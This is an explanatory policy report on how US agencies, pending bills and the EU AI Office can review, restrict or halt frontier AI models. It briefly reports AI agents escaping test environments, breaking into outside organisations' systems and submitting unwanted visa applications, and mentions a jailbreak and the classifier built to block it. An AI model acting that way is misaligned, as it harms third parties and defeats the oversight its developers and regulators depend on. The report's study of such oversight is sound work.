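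The department's best answer is probably that foreign laboratories can use access for distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. If a laboratory can copy much of a model's ability this way, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the same regulations exempt compiled software from the rule on releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from compiled software. The essay concludes that the letter's legal basis was novel and uncertain. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

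#### What each side said

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and still an adviser to Trump, gave the administration's account on X the day after the letter. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Officials had already threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing the threat.

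Anthropic replied that the reported method was narrow. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. In later tests by Anthropic, several weaker models found the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, thought the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents.

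On the technical question, the published evidence favors Anthropic, although much of it comes from Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. No such analysis has settled the dispute in public, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger.

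The dispute about conduct is harder to judge. Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. But compliance was voluntary, and on 12 June the agencies still had seven weeks to design the framework that developers were supposed to follow. Sources on Anthropic's side said in one account that the government had not objected to the planned release and in another that it had explicitly approved it. A formal review would have left a written record of which account was true.

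#### How it ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the method Amazon had found. The classifier now stops that method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public therefore learned the government evaluator's opinion from the company it had evaluated. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about ways round its safeguards, and staff to work alongside government testers.

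When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Hadas Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The word "approve" implies a power that an order had disclaimed four weeks earlier. The White House also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI did so, but objected to making this the long-term default.

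One person familiar with the episode told Axios the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the order's path. CAISSI itself still can't stop anything, but a developer that refuses to cooperate with the voluntary review now risks a letter from another part of the same department.

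This veto is fast. The models went offline about a day after Amazon's call, partly because the department needed no one else's agreement. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that a letter of this kind does not require their approval. That speed would have been valuable if the danger had been as grave as officials believed. But millions of people also lost access without any other department having to be convinced, which is the kind of error that critics of unified leadership have in mind. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

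### The objection about China

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems, and shares in AI companies fell. Sacks called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, said in October that if the United States slows down, its adversaries will carry on, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

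This argument explains Kimi K3 poorly. Developers need months to build such a model, so suspending two American products for under three weeks can hardly have produced it. The argument is stronger as a warning about the future. The order asks for up to 30 days before even trusted partners receive a covered model, and Moonshot has no reason to bring its models to the NSA first. If American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, some customers will switch to Chinese models.

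The harm depends on how predictable the review is. A company can plan for a month's wait by starting the review before it finishes preparing for release, but it cannot plan for a letter that arrives without warning on a Friday afternoon. The June letter also cut off customers in allied countries, who may conclude that a somewhat weaker Chinese model is safer to build a business on. Sacks defended that letter in June, but in July he complained about a problem that a regular review might reduce.

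Some in the administration drew this conclusion. In July it was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry's help and answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets. The plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, was based on FINRA, a private body that brokerage firms fund and the SEC supervises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar, with a board of technical experts and tests developed together with government agencies and national laboratories. Industry funding would solve the problem of the small budget, but at the risk of making the regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing Bessent's plan in July, but by October the administration had chosen a task force instead.

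### The Super Intelligence Force and the Accord

In late September, after several companies had reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies. They signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways". Trump called the principles "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping these commitments.

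Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to Trump and Wiles. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the three vice chairs as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research, and Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside government.

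The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to deliver its recommendations. It first asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Ashley Gold, 2026). Sacks was co-chair of that council in June. If he still is, the main critic of government approval will help write the risk assessment on which the Force relies.

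The Force is meant to provide the benefits of unified leadership without merging agencies. Clayton alone chairs it, companies have an obvious counterpart, and the members have enough authority to make their own departments act. But Clayton does not take over their powers. Under the June order, the NSA's director still decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department keeps its export letters and CAISSI. The Force also has no laboratory, so it mainly coordinates policy and is not a review body.

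The Force may even increase the coordination needed. The June order involves six offices in reviewing models, which makes 15 pairs if each consults all the others, and adding the Force as a seventh body makes 21. Having the six deal only with the Force would require rewriting the order.

Clayton has nevertheless begun to act like an enforcer. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a repeat. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the Force has told AI companies to report incidents. Anthropic had good reason to comply after June, but a company with less to lose might ask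 which law required it to comply.

Under its charter, the Force is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Kupor also wants officials to be able to verify companies' safety claims, possibly with outside auditors who report to company boards.

Democrats doubt that a task force can deliver this. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the plan lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections, and in November introduced a bill for mandatory review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Force can recommend a legal duty to report incidents, but Congress would probably have to create it.

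## American bills for a body that could stop a model

Since December 2024, members of Congress have introduced three bills that go well beyond incident reports and would let federal officials keep a model off the market or take it down. Anthropic has drafted a fourth, and Demis Hassabis has proposed a private body that would test models under federal supervision. None of the five proposals is law. All of them try to settle in advance who may stop a model, a question the Commerce Department answered for itself in June 2026.

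- The AI Safety Review Office, a new office in the Commerce Department, comes from the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney and four other members of the U.S. Senate introduced that December.
- The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It relies on private verifiers and gives the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers.
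- The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the NSA review models before release, according to MeriTalk.
- Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge. The company showed it privately to lawmakers, and Politico described it in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.
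- The standards body comes from a July 2026 essay by Hassabis, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its model is FINRA, the brokerage industry's private regulator.

| | AI Safety Review Office | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The office | Private verifiers with a federal licence | The NSA | Private evaluators on a Commerce Department register | A private body that industry mostly funds |
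| Which models | Over 10²⁶ training operations, if general-purpose or built for a dangerous field | Over 10²⁶ operations; only the biggest developers need a verifier | "Covered" models, under Commerce regulations | Frontier models | Models above set scores on the body's benchmarks |
| Before release | Developer sends in test results; review of up to 90 days | Developer publishes a report; no waiting period | Review of 30 days, plus 30 if needed | Developer tests the model; no government review | Voluntary review of up to 30 days, later a compulsory pass |
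| Who can stop a model | The Under Secretary who runs the office | The Secretary of Commerce | The NSA, through its recommendations | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The body, once a pass is compulsory |
| For how long | Until a new review or an appeal succeeds | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Until the developer carries out the recommendations | As the judge orders | Until the model passes |
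| Appeal | New review, or the Secretary of Commerce | Hearing in the department, then a federal court | None described | Higher court | None described |

### Before release, or only afterwards

Under the 2024 bill, a developer would have run a test designed by the office and submitted the results before release. The test would have compared how far a person could get towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack with the model and without it. That comparison addresses the complaint by Guha and colleagues that a chatbot's dangerous advice may add little to what is on Wikipedia. The Under Secretary could then have chosen to open a review, with 90 days to finish it. The office would have worked with eight named agencies, including the Energy Department and the NSA, but none could have blocked its decision. Of the five designs, this is the closest to unified leadership because it puts standards,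 review and approval power in one office.

The bill banned the release of a model that the Under Secretary had prohibited, but did not clearly ban release during a review. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap with regulations on timing.

The FRONTIER Act lets developers release models without approval, but they must publish a report on a new model's risks and tests by the day of release. The bill focuses more on supervising companies than models. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed private verifier to assess its safety work at least every six months. The verifier sees unredacted records and also covers models that the company uses only internally.

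The standard it applies is peculiar. A developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
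- a cyberattack or a serious crime by a model that no human is meaningfully overseeing;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A private firm would therefore have to weigh a model's possible benefits to millions of people against a small chance of mass death. Safety specialists have no particular skill at estimating those benefits, and the developer has a strong incentive to want a high estimate.

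When a verifier concludes that a catastrophic risk is present or impending, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding. The Secretary appoints the new Under Secretary for AI Security and must consult that official, but may overrule them. Under the 2024 bill, the president would have nominated the Under Secretary and the Senate would have had to confirm the choice.

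This emergency power is newer than the rest of the bill. Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists audits, incident reports and fines in that draft, but no emergency power to stop a model. Eight days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export control letter. LawAI, a legal think tank, concluded that the episode made a federal statute urgently necessary, whether or not the department's decision was wise.

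The July bill would grant the power and make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some letters like the one in June, but not necessarily all, since an official could cite a different reason, such as access by a foreign military.

### One model, two laws

Suppose that both House bills are fully in force and a very large developer has a model ready on 1 March.

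If the model is harmless, the FRONTIER Act hardly affects the launch. The developer publishes its report and releases the model on the same day, 1 March. If its verifier last reported on 1 February, the next routine report is due by 1 August, five months after the release. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer gives the NSA access on 1 March and waits for the review to end, which happens by 31 March, or by 30 April if the agency extends it.

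Now suppose the model can help an amateur build a weapon, and reviewers who start on 1 March need two weeks to discover this. The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on a verifier's warning, so the 20 March date below is an assumption.

| Date | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Developer releases the model | Developer gives the NSA access |
| 15 March | Verifier finds an imminent danger | NSA finds the danger |
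| 18 March | Last day for the verifier to alert the Secretary | Review continues |
| 20 March | Secretary issues a provisional order; users lose access | Review continues |
| 30 March | Last day to ask for a hearing; the developer asks | Review continues |
| 31 March | Order in force | Review ends with recommendations; no release |
| 29 April | Last day to decide the appeal; Secretary rejects it and issues a final order | No release until the developer complies |
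| 28 July | Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | No release until the developer complies |

The public has the dangerous model for 19 days under the first law and not at all under the second. But if one model in twenty is dangerous and the NSA uses its whole review period, the second law also delays 19 harmless models by at least 30 days each, or at least 570 days in total, to prevent those 19 days of exposure. That may still be worthwhile if a single day is enough for a disaster. The case for the second law is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only a check before release works for them, because an order on 20 March can't recall copies that people downloaded on 1 March.

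If the danger turns out to be a false alarm, the developer has lost some launch time under the American AI Security Act, while under the FRONTIER Act users have lost a model they had built into their work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer first gets a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary has the burden of proof, and normally cannot go to court until there is a final order. In the example, that order comes on 29 April, 40 days after the shutdown. The court can overturn it only on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary, and the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it.

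If a provisional order is left to expire, a court may never review it, except on a constitutional claim. A single provisional order could cover a shutdown as long as Anthropic's in June and still have more than three weeks left. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. These restraints are useful, but letting a court hear an urgent challenge to the first order would be a better one.

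Gottheimer's American AI Security Act has a different weakness. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, and mentions no time limit on that condition and no special appeal. It seems the developer would have to keep trying to satisfy the agency, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the government to justify a halt again every 90 days.

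### Default clearance and the reviewer's staff

Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release its model if the government fails to complete the review in time. The 2024 bill had a 90-day limit but stated no consequence for missing it. The effect would probably have been similar, because the bill banned only models that the Under Secretary had prohibited.

The best criticism of default clearance concerns a different text, a framework that OpenAI published in June 2026. OpenAI proposed compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models, without a power to block release, and would have let developers go ahead if the evaluators ran out of time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, replied that such a check constrains developers only to the extent that the evaluator has the capacity to carry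 it out. It is therefore weakest when the evaluator is busiest, which may well be when several companies release major models at once.

If a reviewer can finish only ten of the twelve reviews it owes each year, default clearance prevents a growing backlog by letting two models a year, or one in six, be released unexamined. The workload could be heavier than the number of new models suggests, because Gottheimer's bill also requires a review after a substantial modification. A sensible reviewer would spend its time on the most worrying models and let the others clear by default, but developers could make it harder to identify the worrying ones by submitting several models at once.

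Khan suggests matching the evaluator's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. Gottheimer's bill includes such an extension, but the model is still released if the reviewer misses the second deadline. A bill could also let the reviewer hold a model past the deadline only if it can state in writing what it fears, based on the testing so far. That would keep some pressure on a slow agency without releasing a model that had already alarmed the testers.

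The opposing argument has merit, and Khan accepts part of it. Without a deadline that has consequences, an official who dislikes a company can stop its product by doing nothing, which leaves no decision to challenge in court. American drug reviews also have deadlines, but a drug stays off the market if its review runs late. Whether AI models should follow the same rule depends on how much harm the rare dangerous model would do and whether people trust the officials.

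The Great American AI Act draft has the largest budget of any of these texts. It would have given CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, a statutory basis and $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times what it receives now. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* also gives the $100 million figure. The office could also have charged fees to verifiers and large developers, and paid experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. Khan thinks that running tests is comparatively cheap and that a budget this size would go mainly to scarce experts, whom AI companies also want, and to secure computers for classified work.

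An authorisation like this only permits spending, and Congress still has to provide the money in a separate law. When the sponsors split the draft into smaller bills, the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which includes no such sum. Its only fee covers the cost of keeping a register of developers. The 2024 bill authorised $50 million. The NSA's budget is secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it had enough people to meet a 30-day deadline.

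### When the industry pays

Hassabis wants AI companies to fund the standards body, as brokerage firms fund FINRA, because large-scale testing and top specialists would be expensive. The body would write its own tests, update them perhaps every quarter, and keep some secret so that companies could not train for them. Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the method had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its release in the United States, wherever it was made and whether or not its weights were open. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

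Hassabis told Axios that a majority of the board should be independent and that the body might be running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That date now looks very unlikely, because the administration has chosen a task force instead. In July the White House was considering the SEC as supervisor, which made legal sense because the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee it, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). But Congress wrote that authority for the securities industry, so a compulsory test for AI models would probably need a new law. The SEC's staff also specialise in finance, and if they couldn't judge the AI tests, they would have to trust the people running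 them.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) gave the most detailed reply in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The three compare industry funding to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA addresses this problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry ones. They doubt that this is enough, because the public members' interests can shift over time.

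The comparison with credit rating agencies may fit the other designs better than Hassabis's. Bond issuers could choose their rater, so a strict agency risked losing customers to a lenient one. Hassabis's single standards body would have no rivals, so once testing is compulsory, a company couldn't take its model elsewhere. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the developer hires its verifier from a licensed market. Anthropic's draft also allows laboratories to pay their evaluators, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Even without bribes, verifiers could become lenient if they noticed that lenient firms kept getting hired.

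The FRONTIER Act has some defences against this. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a verifier's licence if it loses its independence or if models it passed prove inadequately protected. The government can order an extra assessment at any time, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. But the bill would also remove one defence by making verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Firms might refuse the work without some protection, but with this much, a careless verifier would stand to lose only its licence.

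Khan questions the need for a private market. Licensed private assessors make sense when the government has too much work to do itself, and there are only about five leading developers. Government testers might be quicker to set up and harder to capture. CAISI's year without a lasting director is a fair objection to relying on them, but private verifiers would not be quick either. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers then have a year after the first suitable licence to hire one. The Secretary's emergency powers would start at once, so for a year and a half or longer the government could stop a model without the reports meant to inform that decision.

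Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separating three jobs that FINRA-style plans put together:

1. Neutral money, none of it from AI companies, pays for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested".
2. Companies pay for shared testing equipment and software, which every evaluator can use.
3. Institutions with a record of public service carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing a body like RAND, which does classified research, with civil liberties groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

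They would also tie several years of company funding to guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. They also want certificates to cover a developer's processes and monitoring, because a model can change soon after it is tested.

The plan takes industry money out of defining "safe", where it could do the most harm, because whoever pays for the definition can make every later test easy without changing any results. But the plan doesn't specify a source for the neutral money. If it comes from Congress, it may be as meagre as CAISI's $10 million. The plan would also make unified leadership harder, since several organisations would have to agree on what a result means. None of them has the power to stop a model, so lawmakers would still have to give that power to someone.

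### A security agency, or a judge

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He is surely right about clearances. The NSA also has secure computers and some of the best hackers in government, so it could begin sooner than a new office. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have full access to each model.

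The weak point of review by the NSA is accountability to the public. The developer would learn the agency's recommendations, and congressional committees might see more, but customers and independent scientists would have little to examine if the agency approved a dangerous model or blocked a harmless one. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do that, so it would have some reason to learn what a model can do and less reason to tell everyone else. The bill also has the agency assess biological, chemical and radiological weapons risks, where it has less experience and would need help from other departments.

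Nguyen and colleagues warn that an evaluation body could become an arm of the intelligence services, or that nobody might examine the most dangerous abilities. They propose setting the levels of secrecy before the first finding: public ratings, confidential results for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances would tell the test designers about real threats but would not write the tests. Gottheimer's bill could adopt most of this. Publishing even a one-line result for each model would let outsiders count how many had been released by default clearance.

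Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge in Washington, rather than an agency, would decide whether to suspend a model. Evaluators who find an imminent danger must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and only the department may then ask the judge for a suspension. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

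Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays on until the department has persuaded a judge, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it is off while the parties dispute the danger. A judge is hard for a president to pressure and can act within a day if the case is urgent, but has no technical staff and must choose between each side's experts. Anthropic's preference is understandable, since it lost its two best products in June because of an unexplained letter, but it also serves the company's interests.

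The draft is milder than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a few months earlier. He wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected the company's published framework and would let the government "block or deter" dangerous releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

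Both texts would let the government act only on the largest dangers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay on the FRONTIER Act, points out that developers would still have to report many incidents in which nobody had been hurt, such as a theft of model weights or a model deceiving its own developer. The 2024 bill set a lower bar, letting the Under Secretary prohibit a model whose weapons or hacking risks were "insufficiently mitigated" without having to show that disaster was close.

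### Where the bills stand

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will expire then. The 2024 bill expired in the same way about two weeks after its introduction. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, when Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package. Eleven other bills from the Great American AI Act draft had passed the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor. Gottheimer's bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees only in November.

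By then attention had moved to chips. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected that the outgoing Congress might restrict chip exports and listed safety rules for frontier models among the next Congress's work. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) likewise described AI safety legislation as an opportunity for the coming year. All of these proposals will therefore probably need new sponsors or have to be reintroduced in January.

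The Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That is too few to override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber, and Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back. A law therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes. Some Republican votes are available, since the FRONTIER Act and Gottheimer's bill each have a Republican sponsor. In September the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, was also working on a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

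Representative Ro Khanna and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. Khanna has called for certification of new models and a new federal agency, according to Semafor, and Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, without which an order to stop a model would have little effect.

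Congress also has trouble deciding which of its committees should handle AI. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

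## The European Union: one office for the largest models, national authorities for the rest

The European Union already has a law that lets a public authority keep a dangerous model off the market, as the American bills would. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the products that other companies build with those models.

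### Who supervises what

The Act distinguishes models from AI systems. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and it may run on another company's model. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

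Since July 2026, when lawmakers amended the Act, the division has looked like this:

| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| An AI feature inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that another firm builds on the model | National authority |
| AI in a medical device | National authority for that product |
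| A bank's own credit-scoring system | National financial supervisor |
| AI that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

If the recruitment tool breaks the rules because of a flaw in the underlying model, the national authority can act against the tool, but only the Office can act against the model's developer. The firm that built the tool can complain to the Office under Article 89, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

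Two advisory bodies connect the Office with the member states and with outside experts. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the Office must consult it before evaluating a model. Codes of practice are voluntary rules that help companies meet the Act's duties, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it judges whether one is adequate. The scientific panel consists of independent experts. Under Article 90 it can send the Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a systemic risk, and national authorities can pay for its experts' advice. Neither body can order the Office to act or stop it from acting. But an alert leaves a record, so officials who ignored one could not claim after an accident that they had no warning.

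### Five powers over a model

The Act gives the Commission a series of powers over the developers of general-purpose models, and the Office exercises them:

1. Under Article 91, it can require documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model.
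3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the Act or, if an evaluation has raised serious concern, to reduce a risk.
4. Under the same article, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. The Office can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

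Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release, but the developer does not have to wait for the result. The Commission therefore does not have approval power. In this respect the EU's Act is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to Gottheimer's bill, but unlike the FRONTIER Act, it lets officials restrict a model even when no catastrophe is imminent.

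### The first four months

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. The Office began using them that month by requesting information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

The Office sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked developers about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

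Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, discussed the AI Office's safety requests to OpenAI and Anthropic at a summit in Dublin in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. It could back its request for more with the threat of a fine, whereas the British institute could only have asked again.

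Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because the Act applies to companies that place models on the EU market, while both incidents happened during the companies' own tests. If it covers only released models, the Office has little authority before release. Anderljung and colleagues argue that serious risks can already arise during that period.

The requests also had a confusing title, "Simple request for information". In the amended Act's rules on AI systems, this term means a request that a company may decline to answer, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding, and Mätzler warns that they were less simple than the title suggests.

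The Office needs equipment as well as legal authority to use the second power. In September the Commission was still building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these environments are ready, the Office will have to rely on outside experts or on tests by the developers. By early December the Office did not appear to have moved beyond requests to an evaluation, a restriction or a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct faults than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

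The Office also takes tips from insiders. An engineer at a model developer can report a danger through an anonymous inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Learning about an unevaluated model this way takes few resources.

### Moving supervision to the centre

The clearest test of the argument for unified leadership began on 19 November 2025, when the European Commission proposed amending the Act to move more supervision from national authorities to the Office. The Commission's reasons in the proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), closely matched the first premises of that argument: member states struggled to find specialists, and companies would deal with one regulator instead of many. A single authority would also avoid conflicting interpretations.

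The original Act gave the Office a role in supervising some products that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The omnibus makes the Office the only supervisor of most such products and extends its supervision to AI inside very large platforms and search engines. The Commission already supervises those platforms under the Digital Services Act and, according to its *Digital package*, wanted to align its enforcement of the two laws.

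Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council, where national governments sit, on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the Office's enforcement powers began. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), differs from the proposal in several ways.

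| | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own products that stay with national authorities | AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Also critical infrastructure, courts, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions |
| Product and model from two companies in one group | National authorities | AI Office |
| The Office's enforcement powers over products | The Commission defines them later | The law defines them |
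| Independent checks that some high-risk products need before sale | The Commission may delegate them | The Commission must delegate them |
| Request for action from a national authority | No procedure | The Office must reply within four months |

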